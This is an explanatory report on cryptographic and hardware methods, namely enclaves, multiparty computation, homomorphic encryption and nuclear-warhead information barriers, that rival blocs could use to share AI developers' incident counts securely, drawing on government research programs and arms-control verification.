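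Someone could also attack the server before it arrives. A key stolen at a warehouse would still work after the machine moved into the guarded room. When the machine goes into service, Sakurai recommends resetting the stored information an attacker could use to forge attestations. This helps against theft before delivery, but not against a chip maker that builds in a weakness.

### Proving which machine is answering

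Guards are of little use if the developers unknowingly send their counts to a machine somewhere else. Standard attestation shows which program is running, but not where. Researchers have proposed several ways to verify the machine's location.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers signed messages from servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. But Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who steals the chip's key can fake its location by putting the key in another computer near the server.

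Another option is to have the owner vouch for the machine. Every chip has a unique number that appears in its attestation or in the maker's certificate. In Sakurai's system, an organisation signs a certificate for the number of each chip it manages, and the user checks that this number matches the chip's. A key stolen from another server fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's number. The check takes about 5 milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs.

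*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a similar plan from Intel. Either the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager signs the statement, and Intel's software makes it valid for five years unless the signer chooses another period. A machine could easily move to a different room or owner in that time.

In a more elaborate approach, Rezabek and colleagues compare the enclave's attestation with one from a separate security chip that the cloud company has certified, to show that both come from the same machine. This also depends on the cloud company being honest.

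None of these methods can protect a machine from its own custodian, so they solve only half of the problem for rival states. But they would work well with a jointly guarded server. Both blocs could sign a certificate for that one chip and reject all others. A government would then have to get past the other bloc's guards to attack the certified chip, instead of buying an identical server and attacking it at leisure.

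### American and Chinese chips

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, which gives the Chinese side another reason for doubt. Sakurai notes that the chip maker knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. A maker acting under government orders could therefore forge an attestation without touching the machine, and guards and seals would not reveal the forgery. Rezabek and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, assume that the maker is honest.

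There are at least partial Chinese alternatives. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built confidential computing for AI chips or announced plans to. But American officials would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip that Chinese officials have about an Intel chip. Arm, a British company, has designed an enclave called CCA, but Sakurai had to test it on simulated hardware because no production chips were available.

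The two sides could in theory disclose a chip's design and then scan sample chips to check that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues list such checks among the problems that still need research, and checking a modern processor is much harder than checking a simple device that both sides can take apart.

### Splitting the secrets between enclaves

Whether using chips from several makers is safer depends on how the developers use them. If they send their full counts to both an Intel enclave and a Huawei enclave, they can compare the two answers and notice if one is false. However, either maker could leak every count, so secrecy is weaker than with one enclave.

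Secret sharing avoids this. Each bloc could run one server in its own building, inside an enclave on a chip of its own choice. If the first country's government broke into its own enclave, it would find only shares that are useless on their own. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's chips to keep its counts secret, and they would not need a jointly guarded site. They would still need the SPDZ tags to detect false results, since a government could forge its own server's attestation.

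In this arrangement, the enclaves add a second layer of protection by making it harder for a hacker or a bribed technician to collect the shares from both servers.

The drawback is that the servers must again use multiparty computation. This works for the weekly count, but *FESC* needed gigabytes of preparatory data to run a language model on one short text. For now, a model that reads incident reports would be far more practical in a single enclave, though the blocs would then have to agree on who made the chip and who guards it.

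## Choosing a method on the evidence of government programs

The American government has funded research on secure computation since at least 2006, which gives some record of how the methods perform outside universities. The main programs were run by DARPA, which funds research for the military, and IARPA, which funds it for the intelligence services. Their contractors built working prototypes, and in one case government staff tried them on real data. There is little public evidence that any agency later adopted them.

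| Program | Agency | Dates | Aim | Intended problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROCEED | DARPA | Under way by 2011, now complete | Faster computing on encrypted data | Email filters between classified networks, private maps and internet calls |
| SPAR | IARPA | October 2011 to June 2014, pilot in July 2015 | Private searches of large databases | Sharing among agencies and with companies |
| Brandeis | DARPA | From about 2015 | Systems that use private data only for an agreed purpose | Disaster relief by several nations |
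| HECTOR | IARPA | Launched in September 2019, planned for five years | Software tools for non-specialists | Sealed auctions, elections, treaty negotiation |
| DPRIVE | DARPA | Announced in March 2020 | A special chip for encrypted computing | Any work too slow on ordinary chips |

### How homomorphic encryption works

PROCEED, HECTOR and DPRIVE all dealt with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The SCRAM platform used this encryption to add up companies' losses.

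A toy version shows the idea. Suppose C and D share a secret key, the number 10,007. To encrypt a count, each adds a random multiple of 100 and a random multiple of the key:

C: 5 + 3 × 100 + 52 × 10,007 = 520,669

D: 2 + 4 × 100 + 31 × 10,007 = 310,619

A server that doesn't know the key adds the two results and returns 831,288. C divides this by the key and keeps the remainder, 707. The last two digits, 07, are the sum of 5 and 2.

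The random multiples of 100 are called noise. They help to hide the counts, but they grow with every calculation. If the server multiplies the two encrypted numbers instead, the remainders 305 and 402 become 122,610, which is larger than the key. C's decryption then gives 26 instead of 10. Real systems use far larger numbers, which allow more multiplications, but the noise still eventually grows large enough to make decryption fail.

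In 2009, Craig Gentry found a way around this called bootstrapping. The server uses an encrypted copy of the key to run the decryption procedure on the encrypted number, while everything stays encrypted. This produces a fresh encryption of the same number with less noise. The server can repeat this step as often as needed, so it can compute anything, but DARPA (2020) describes the extra work as massive.

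### From a hundred trillion times slower to a million

Estimates of how much fully homomorphic encryption originally slowed computation differ widely. RAND's *Ramifications of DARPA's Programming Computation on Encrypted Data Program* (2014) puts Gentry's first version at a hundred trillion times slower than ordinary computing and gives PROCEED's goal as ten million. DARPA's *PROCEED* gives a starting point of nearly ten billion and puts multiparty computation at typically at least a hundred times slower than ordinary computing.

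By 2021, homomorphic encryption slowed computation by a factor of about a million, according to DARPA's Tom Rondeau in Route Fifty's *DARPA picks teams to bring homomorphic encryption to life* (2021). He also said that a millisecond's work would take weeks. These claims are inconsistent, because a million milliseconds is about 17 minutes, and taking two weeks would mean a slowdown of more than a billion.

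The difference between a millionfold and a billionfold slowdown hardly matters for the weekly alert. An ordinary processor can add five numbers and check the total in roughly ten nanoseconds, which would become a hundredth of a second at the lower figure and ten seconds at the higher. A language model that normally needs ten seconds to read an incident report would take nearly four months even at the lower figure.

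DARPA officials have disagreed about how far PROCEED got. AFCEA, a military communications association, cited the agency's John Launchbury in reporting that the program had made encrypted computing practical. In 2020, Rondeau called running encrypted computing in software on ordinary hardware "a nearly impossible challenge". DARPA responded with DPRIVE, in which four teams, led by Duality Technologies, Galois, SRI International and Intel, set out to design chips that would cut computing times from weeks to seconds or even milliseconds. Around 2023, Intel's Cammarota wrote that the company was midway through the second of three phases, designing a chip called HERACLES.

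Apple, Microsoft and Google are among the companies that have deployed homomorphic encryption, according to *HEIR* (2025), which presents software for translating ordinary programs into encrypted ones. HECTOR similarly aimed to let programmers use these methods without being cryptographers. Its plans, which Heiligman presented to possible contractors in *HECTOR Proposers' Day Brief* (2017), called for protocols 10 to 100 times as fast and ruled out any improvement that relied on trusted hardware.

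### Government staff try SPAR

IARPA's SPAR program came closest to real use. It addressed the case where an agency wants to look up one name in another organisation's database. Sending the name would tell the database's owner whom the agency suspects, while copying the whole database would give the agency data on everyone else in it.

SPAR's contractors put a third computer between the record owner's computer and the searcher's. It stores the owner's encrypted records without the key and searches an encrypted index jointly with the searcher's computer. It also checks every search against the owner's rules without seeing either the search or the rules.

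IARPA's *Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR)* shows that teams made different tradeoffs between speed, secrecy and storage. They tested their systems on databases of 10 terabytes with 100 million records. IBM's system was about as fast as an ordinary database but took up to seven times the storage. Columbia University's was up to seven times slower and doubled the storage. Stealth Software Technologies' system had the strongest security, but its 600-fold overhead made it practical only for searches with few results.

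In July 2015, government staff used all three systems to search real data. *Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR) Pilot Final Report* (Fuller, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) describes the results. The staff completed most of their tasks and found the speed acceptable, although some searches on Columbia's system took hours. They cared more about predictable search times than about the average time. Stealth's system, the slowest on paper, did well with them because its speed was consistent.

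The weak points were practical problems rather than flaws in the cryptography. IBM's system needed more than 600 entries to express three simple rules about permitted searches. Software errors sometimes blocked searches that the rules allowed. Only one person could search at a time, and all three systems struggled to take in millions of new records a day.

Fuller and colleagues believe that much of SPAR's speed came from the third computer. But whoever runs that computer must not collude with either the owner or the searcher, so both have to agree on the operator. Agencies of one government can probably do that. Rival blocs would again have the problem of finding a neutral party to run the server.

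### Disaster relief among invented countries

*Privacy Technologies for Controlled Information Sharing in Coalition Operations* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2017) describes a scenario involving several nations, from work that SRI International led in the Brandeis program. A typhoon has hit three Pacific island countries, and a deadly infectious disease is spreading. Ships from other nations could bring food and medicine, but their owners don't want to reveal the ships' locations, top speeds or cargo.

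The simulation used fictional countries with the names and geography of Philippine islands and an epidemic generated by a computer model, so no government risked a real secret.

One task was to match aid to the communities that needed it. Each provider entered its supplies and costs into a multiparty computation, which assigned a provider to each community. Myers and colleagues noticed that if the computation always chose the cheaper of two providers, both would learn from the assignment whose costs were lower. They therefore had it choose the cheaper provider only a set percentage of the time, which makes the aid more expensive but leaves the providers unsure which of them is cheaper.

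Another task was to find hospital berths for injured people. Suppose a community needs 64. The system asks each ship whether it has 64 free, then 32, then 16, until the confirmed berths add up to enough. A ship that answers no to 32 and yes to 16 reveals that it has between 16 and 31. Myers and colleagues measured such leaks in bits, where each bit leaked halves the range of equally likely values. They could reduce the leak by asking about berths and arrival time in a single question, because a "no" might then mean only that the ship was too far away.

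By the same measure, a yes-or-no weekly alert would reveal at most one bit a week, or 52 bits a year, about all five developers' counts together, while a published total could reveal almost nine bits every week.

*DARPA's Investments in Real World Cryptography* (Baron, 2019) outlines a later task, scheduling ships from several nations at ten ports. A two-party computation checked whether each ship could use each port, comparing secrets such as the ship's draught and the harbour's depth. A three-party computation then spread the ships evenly across the ports. Neither account gives running times, but Myers and colleagues report that their encrypted database could be set to leak less or to run faster, and that some settings limited frequently used tables to about 5,000 records. That limit would be high enough for the developers' incident reports.

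### Satellite collisions and unexplained faults

Satellite operators have a problem more like the developers'. Two operators want to know whether their satellites might collide, but neither wants to reveal its orbits. RAND proposed that each enter its projected orbit into a secure computation that reveals only the risk of collision. Hemenway, Lu, Ostrovsky and Welser carried out a calculation of this kind in 2016. Myers and colleagues cite it as an example of what multiparty computation can do.

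RAND suggested a second use that is even closer to AI incidents. When a satellite malfunctions, its owner may not know whether the cause is internal or external, such as a burst of radiation. Owners could privately compare what went wrong and where. If several satellites had similar trouble in the same place, the cause was probably external. C could learn in the same way whether its five incidents came from its own mistakes or from an attacker who was also attacking D and E.

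Satellite operators have a stronger incentive to be honest than developers do, because an operator that enters a false orbit puts its own satellite at risk, while a developer that enters a false 0 protects its reputation and leaves everyone exposed to the harm from the missed alert. RAND also warned that allies comparing war plans could enter invented plans to learn what the others intend, which is harder to do with facts about orbits.

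### Matching suspects across Europe

The best example of private matching in regular government use is by Europe's financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive reports of suspicious transactions. They have exchanged information over a network called FIU.net since 2002. Its matching tool, Ma3tch, lets each unit turn names from its files into a filter that doesn't show the names. Comparing filters gives a "hit" or "no hit", and the files stay where they are. Tax and financial-crime investigators use the same tool in FCInet, a separate system with no central database.

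Ma3tch also finds approximate matches, which helps when names are misspelled. The SPAR pilot's evaluators listed approximate matching among the features their systems still lacked, and most private set intersection protocols lack it too. In exchange, Ma3tch probably provides weaker secrecy, because a unit that holds another's filter may be able to test any name it likes, as with the MISP team's downloadable filters. European offices that work under common laws can accept this risk more easily than rival powers could.

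Despite FIU.net's quick matching, the European Commission still listed slow dissemination of information as one of the financial intelligence units' problems in 2019, Wahl reports in *eucrim*. Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025) reports that an upgraded FIU.net went live on 3 February 2025 and that the Commission promised faster exchange and "cross-matching". The network also has a custodian of sorts. Europol hosted it from 2016, and the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority must take over its management by 10 July 2027, according to the European Union's *Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024).

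The nearest American equivalent deals with the developers' own kind of data. *Privacy-Preserving Collaboration Using Cryptography* describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory built multiparty computations on internet addresses and software vulnerabilities for the Department of Homeland Security. The laboratory connected several of them to a shared command system, a step beyond laboratory testing but short of regular use.

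### Why so few prototypes entered service

Some of the causes are well documented. Homomorphic encryption was too slow for most work, and SPAR's systems were too slow to serve many users at once. The software was also unfinished, partly by design, since HECTOR's plans called for "research-grade" rather than "production-grade" code.

Users also had little reason to switch. Fuller and colleagues concluded that SPAR would be hard to install where agencies already shared data, because staff would notice only slower searches. Staff would accept the delay if it gave them data they could not otherwise get. This is encouraging for an incident alert between rivals, because it would not replace an existing system.

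Legal permission does not seem to be enough to get institutions to share data. American and European laws already let banks share information about suspicious activity, but according to a conference abstract published by NIST, few take part because they fear exposing commercially sensitive information. Legal arrangements can also take time, even when the cryptography is ready. In September 2025, Stealth began a year-long, $1.35 million project to produce statistics by multiparty computation. Its description, *Secure Multiparty Computation: A Case Study*, puts data-access agreements before any publication of results.

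Other explanations are conjecture. Perhaps no operating agency had a budget to finish what the research agencies had started. Some systems may be in secret use, since the SPAR evaluators described the pilot's actual purpose only in a separate document. IARPA said in 2017 that over 70% of its completed research had passed to government partners, but that figure covered research ranging from quantum computing to face recognition and didn't measure how much of it entered regular use.

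RAND's explanation, a 2014 forecast, is that these methods suit only parties that trust each other moderately. Parties with more trust simply share their data, while those with very little won't believe the data the other side enters. RAND also expected many parties to choose cheaper alternatives, such as a clean machine that both sides watch while it runs.

Nearly all the real tests took place within one government or among allies, who had little reason to sabotage each other. They show that people can use the software and that it is fast enough for some jobs, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would withstand a hostile state that runs one of the system's servers.

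### Which method for which job

Homomorphic encryption needs heavy calculation even for simple tasks, while multiparty computation needs less calculation but more messages, as Bluemke, Collins and colleagues note in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. The table assumes that the developers choose the versions best suited to rival blocs.

| Method | What the parties must trust | What it can compute | Typical slowdown | Worst failure |
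|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation | At least one server not to collude with the rest | Anything in principle, sums and comparisons most easily | At least 100 times, plus waiting for messages | The servers collude and read every input |
| Private set intersection | At least one key holder not to collude, and participants not to fish | Exact matches between lists | Minutes for dozens of lists with 100,000 or more entries | Colluders read whole lists, or an attacker learns that a victim has noticed it |
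| Homomorphic encryption with a split key | At least one key holder to refuse improper decryption | Anything in principle, sums most easily | Small for sums, about a million times for general work on ordinary chips in 2021 | The key holders collude and decrypt every stored input |
| Enclave | The chip maker, and whoever can reach the machine | Almost any program | Usually under 15% with well-configured software | The host steals a key and reads everything, while attestation still looks valid |

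For the weekly count, multiparty computation with one server in each bloc is the best choice. Homomorphic encryption would be a close second. With it, each developer could send its encrypted count to the other four, and all five could repeat the calculation to check it. But any key holder could block an alert by refusing to help decrypt it.

Private set intersection is the right method for the indicators, and a jointly guarded enclave is the right one for incident reports written in ordinary prose. Until the blocs can agree on an enclave, people will have to read the reports.

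Starting with the count would make sense because it needs the least computing. If its secrecy failed completely, the rivals would learn five small numbers a week. A breach of an enclave holding incident reports could give them working instructions for defeating each other's safeguards.

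## Information barriers in nuclear warhead inspection

A shared machine is useful only if both blocs believe that it keeps their secrets and that its answer is true. Researchers have worked on a very similar problem in nuclear disarmament since the late 1980s. When a state promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors must confirm that the object in the container is a warhead without learning how it is built. An information barrier is a device meant to satisfy both demands by measuring the object's radiation and showing the inspectors only an agreed answer, usually a green or red light.

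The full measurement would reveal too much about the warhead's design. The plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and an expert could use a detailed reading to work out which materials are present, how much there is of each and something about their arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also bars inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons from receiving design information, even if the host is willing to share it.

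### Why each side suspects the device

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two checks that an information barrier must pass. In certification, the host, the state that owns the warhead, makes sure that the device leaks nothing, whether by design or through a fault. In authentication, the inspector makes sure that the device's light reflects a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to turn it green.

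The host and the inspector both need to check the measuring device, but each check makes the other harder because whoever held the device last could have altered it. If the inspector brings the device, the host will want to take it apart to look for a hidden recorder. If the host then keeps it overnight, the inspector can't be sure that the host did nothing else to it. After the measurement, the inspector will want to take the device home to examine it, but the host will not want to release it because it has just handled secret information.

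The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency faced this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002 and aimed to place surplus weapons material under international monitoring. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo report in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the three parties built a prototype barrier but never settled how to authenticate it. If the agency built the equipment, the states might need 18 months to review it. The parties preferred that the states build several copies, so that the agency could take some away to examine and seal the rest. New governments in Washington and Moscow let the project end after nearly 200 meetings.

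American officials once certified a barrier for use on a secret object with Russian visitors present. But the visitors had no way to authenticate the barrier, as Glaser, Barak and colleagues note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020).

### Attributes and templates

A barrier can check an object against a list of agreed properties, called attributes. The Trilateral Initiative chose three: the object contains plutonium, the plutonium has at most one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, and its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. The low share of plutonium-240 distinguishes weapons material from the plutonium that power reactors usually produce. This method needs no reference warhead, but any large enough piece of plutonium with the right isotopic ratio will pass.

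The alternative is to compare the object with a template, a stored reading from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This comparison works with simpler detectors and takes minutes rather than hours. However, the template is a secret that someone has to store, and it fits only one type of warhead. The inspectors also need a good reason to believe that the reference warhead was genuine.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

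In 2007, Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without had collaborated on such research. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes two prototypes of the same design, one built in each country. Each had a radiation detector and a battery-powered electronic unit that showed a green or red light and then immediately deleted its data.

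The team built the device from ordinary commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module, and could then take the removed one away to examine. After the measurement, the inspector could still check every module except the one that had processed the data. This limits the conflict over who keeps the device to that module.

The two countries tested the prototypes in a 2009 exercise. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, Britain played the inspecting country, Luvania, and radioactive cobalt replaced plutonium. Both prototypes worked. But the exercise left out the hardest part, which is authenticating the equipment used inside the dismantlement building, all of which the host supplied.

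The next version measured real plutonium and checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples that weighed hundreds of grams and had a range of ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were present. The team then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

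The programmers wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler to translate it into machine code. An inspector would have to check the compiler too, or compare its output with the Ada code. The other was in assembly language, which is harder to read but corresponds almost line by line to what the processor does. By 2015 the team had not reported which was easier to authenticate.

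Norway and the United Kingdom called the device a research tool and warned that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. The team published its complete designs and software in 2016. Plant (2019) writes in *The Disarmament Laboratory* that later research has discussed the device but not built much on it. He considers the political achievement more important, because both countries had faced questions about whether they could work together without spreading weapons knowledge.

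The project also distinguished trust from confidence. Researchers at King's College London, who studied student exercises for the two governments, defined trust as a belief about the other side's intentions and confidence as a judgment based on evidence. Two states that trust each other very little can still be confident that they would notice cheating. Conversely, inspectors who become friendly with their hosts can mistake familiarity for evidence. Secrecy also limits how much the evidence can show. In *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, Reistad and Elbahtimy conclude that complete confidence is probably impossible or at best very hard to achieve, which leaves some role for trust.

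Britain and Norway are allies, so their experience shows that joint design can work but not that it would survive real hostility.

### Checking warheads with an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser concluded that almost thirty years of research had produced no information barrier that both sides would accept. They attributed this to the electronics, since most designers had advocated simplicity but used complicated parts.

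| Device | Main processor | Speed | System software |
|---|---|---|---|
| American attribute system for the Trilateral Initiative | Intel 486, one of five computers | 66 MHz | DOS or Windows |
| Its American successor | Intel-type processor, with a separate simple chip as the barrier | Not given; 12 MHz for the barrier | Windows XP; custom for the barrier |
| UK-Norway device | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
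| Princeton's first device, 2015 | Xilinx Zynq | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Kütt and Glaser's device | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

Kütt and Glaser's own device is an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s with two homemade expansion cards and a standard radiation detector. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, mapped its whole circuit and rebuilt it from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser also argue that the chip's makers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a back door for an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined.

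The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection. It sorts them into 12 energy bands and compares each band's count, M, with the template's count, T:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

If the template has 10,000 counts in a band and the new reading has 10,100, that band adds 1 to the score. A reading of 11,000 would add 100. The object passes if the total score stays below an agreed limit.

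Kütt and Glaser tested small laboratory sources rather than weapons material. They used a cobalt source as the valid item and added a weak caesium source to make an invalid one. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. Glaser and colleagues later used the method on a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, which passed all 100 tests, but this trial included no invalid items.

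The program is about 4,000 bytes long, roughly as many characters as a page and a half of text, and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. An inspector could go through it one instruction at a time.

However, a government could make a new chip that looks like an old 6502. Kütt and Glaser therefore planned to compare chips with the known circuit using X-ray microscopy, or to find ways to confirm the chips' age. The detector, power supply and expansion cards also need checking.

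#### A template on a punched card

The template needs protection between inspections. Glaser and colleagues store it on a punched card with 512 positions, which hold the 12 counts, a checksum and 208 arbitrary bits that the host chooses. When the parties first accept the template, the machine publishes the card's hash. It recalculates the hash at every later inspection, so the host cannot change the card undetected.

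The arbitrary bits make the card's contents too hard to guess from the hash, and developers could protect a hashed weekly count the same way.

A card also allows gradual disclosure. The host can cover it with a mask that has a few holes, for example to show that a count is below some limit. If relations improve, the host can use a new mask that reveals more, without changing the card or its hash.

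### Measurements that never record the secret

Some researchers want to avoid collecting the secret data at all. They borrow from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu et al., 2025) illustrates the idea with a ring-shaped tunnel blocked by a locked door that opens with a password. Someone who claims to know the password enters by either branch while a second person waits outside. The second person then calls out which branch to return by. A liar cannot open the door, so they have an even chance of being in the right branch each time. The chance that a liar passes 16 rounds is one in 65,536, and the second person never learns the password.

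In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical zero-knowledge test for warheads. It uses detectors that form bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics. The host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. If a genuine warhead would produce 300 bubbles in one detector and 720 in another, the host preloads 700 and 280, and both show 1,000 after the measurement, apart from random variation. A fake that produced only 650 bubbles in the second detector would leave it at 930. The inspector sees these totals but not the 300 or the 720.

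The host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. If the host prepared a set for a fake, the inspector might use it on the reference warhead, where it would fail.

#### An X-ray method and its limits

A method from MIT sends X-rays through the warhead and then onto a foil whose composition only the host knows. A single detector measures the radiation from the foil as one number. The inspector compares the numbers for the reference warhead and the test object at several random angles.

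Many one-number measurements may together reveal a lot, even though each reveals little. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, simulated 1,030 such measurements of simple layered spheres and reconstructed the layers approximately. They assumed a symmetrical object with a known centre and left the foil out of the simulation. Even so, it seems wise to fix the number of measurements in advance, for the same reason the weekly alert allows only one run.

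#### The Chinese scheme of 2025

Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose an inspection method that needs no reference warhead. In their design, neutrons from the test object pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes. The host fills 60% of the holes in a secret pattern, which scrambles the image that reaches 1,024 bubble detectors. A neural network trained on simulated measurements then predicts whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

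The whole study is a simulation. Fakes with less-enriched uranium, or with 4 of the 12 kilograms missing, gave clearly different readings, but loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as the warhead passed. Lyu and colleagues count that pass as a success because it shows that the result doesn't depend on the secret design. But it also means a host could present loose uranium and keep the warhead, although it would have to give up a bomb's worth of material.

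The neural network also brings back software that both sides have to check. This software receives only scrambled readings, so a flaw is more likely to produce a false answer than to leak a warhead design.

China has discussed warhead inspection with at least one rival power. Plant mentions a meeting with British experts at China's nuclear weapons laboratory in Mianyang, but neither government has disclosed much beyond the location.

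#### A neutron beam and no computer

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that even an Apple IIe has software and stored data that someone must authenticate. They built a barrier that runs no software, using about 500 separate electronic parts that an inspector can X-ray, test or cut open. Sensitive signals appear in only 15 of these parts.

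The device sends pulses of neutrons through the object to a detector two metres away. Slow neutrons arrive later than fast ones, and uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of particular speeds. The circuit counts arrivals between 54 and 58 microseconds after each pulse, when uranium-235 should leave a gap, and between 95 and 105 microseconds, when it should not. The circuit blocks all other signals. A uranium sheet of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam so that the two counts do not reveal how much uranium the object contains.

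The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of six times the statistical uncertainty. The result comes from two days when the neutron source was stable. On another day, its output varied by more than 15%.

The test objects were simple plates. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested fakes made of the right material in the wrong shape. They also have not worked out how to certify the detector, the cables and the neutron source.

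They also describe a way to choose equipment in which the inspector supplies several identical copies, the host takes all but two apart, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. Their formula for the chance of missing a substitution, 2/[n(n − 1)], gives one in 45 for ten copies, but this is the chance that two altered copies both survive. A single altered copy, which may be enough to leak a secret, would survive one time in five.

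### What a green light means

A yes-or-no answer protects secrets by leaving out details that would help inspectors interpret it. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site to plan how they would use a radiation detector. The hosts would not describe the container or the building in enough detail for the inspectors to judge whether someone could fool the detector, so they left without a workable plan. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors need to understand the site and its routines before they can learn much from a measurement.

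A red light is also ambiguous. At the limit Glaser and colleagues chose for their plutonium test, about one genuine object in a thousand fails by chance. Age or small differences in manufacture could cause more failures. If the device has deleted its data, nobody can look for the cause. The Trilateral Initiative ended without a decision on what should happen after an unexpected result.

The weekly alert has the same weakness. "No alert" could mean a quiet week, a faulty connection to one developer's records, or a false count. The developers should therefore agree beforehand on what to check after a surprising result and who may see the details.

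### The initialisation problem

Even with a perfect information barrier, inspection has to start with an object that someone vouches for. At a workshop that Britain and Norway held in London in 2011, delegates from 13 other countries discussed the "initialisation problem" of making sure that an item entering the inspection system is what its owner claims. A state that introduced a convincing fake at the start could pass every later test with identical fakes.

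The usual proposal for templates is to let inspectors pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, because a state that relies on its missiles for defence is unlikely to arm them with fakes. The inspectors must then keep the warhead under seal or in sight until they have measured it. An American government study in the 1990s found that inspectors might have to follow a warhead from its military base to be sure it was genuine.

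Incident records have no equally good starting point. The nearest equivalent would be to sample the live security logs that a developer's own staff use, because false logs would weaken the developer's own security. But a company can copy and edit a log much more easily than a government can build a second warhead, and publishing a hash of the log would reveal only edits made after the hash was published.

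### From warheads to incident reports

No state has verified the dismantlement of another state's warheads under an arms control agreement. Plant notes that even New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, used radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Research on warhead inspection therefore offers tested ideas but no example of two rivals relying on an information barrier.

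The incident alert is also a harder problem because it depends on counts that the developers enter, whereas a warhead barrier measures the object itself. In a warhead inspection, one side is the host and the other is the inspector, but with the alert each bloc is both, so each has to certify and authenticate the same machine.

Joint design should help in both cases, because each side can object to a part before anyone builds it. Simplicity helps too, and the weekly count is simple enough that a 6502 could add the five numbers and compare the total with 12. The developers could send couriers with punched cards to a room that both blocs guard, and a lamp would show the answer. A fixed circuit might be better still, since nobody could reprogram it to compute something else. But couriers are of little use in an emergency, so multiparty computation remains the better choice for the count.

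The blocs most need a shared machine for incident reports, but a machine for that task cannot be simple. A language model with 229 billion parameters, like the one in the enclave speed tests, would fill the memory of about 3.5 million Apple IIes even at one byte per parameter. Inspectors can read a 4,000-byte program in full and X-ray a chip with 4,237 transistors, but they could check only samples of a modern server, which has billions of transistors and runs millions of lines of code.

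## Auditing the software when governments distrust each other

The software for an incident alert would be longer than the Apple IIe's 4,000-byte program, and one bloc may have to rely on code that the other wrote. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, worked on an early version of this problem.

### Seismic stations for a test-ban treaty

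To check a ban on nuclear tests, one country (the monitor) would place seismic stations on the territory of another (the host) and have them send readings home. The monitor must know that the host has not altered the readings, since a host that had tested a bomb could substitute a recording from a quiet day. The host must be able to read everything the stations send, because a sealed station could also transmit military secrets.

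Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains why a single shared key does not prevent both forged readings and hidden messages. If the host has the key in advance, it can forge readings. If it gets the key only after each transmission, any hidden message has already left the country.

The station encrypts each message with a secret key, and the host has only the matching decryption key, so the host can read each message before forwarding it but cannot create one. Every genuine message also contains an agreed pattern, such as 16 zeros after 48 bits of data. A forged message would have about a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to that pattern.

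In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons later linked several such channels, so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. Nobody could forge data undetected unless all the parties colluded. A more recent design, the "Red Box" in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, also lets the host redact parts of the data without making the monitor doubt the rest. A developer might want to redact an incident log in the same way.

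### The subliminal channel

The host can confirm that a message decrypts to the expected reading, but several encrypted versions may decrypt to the same reading. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key decrypts the output of both. The station can send a hidden 0 by encrypting the reading with the first key, or a hidden 1 by using the second. The monitor knows both keys and can tell which one the station used, while the host sees only the correct reading. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

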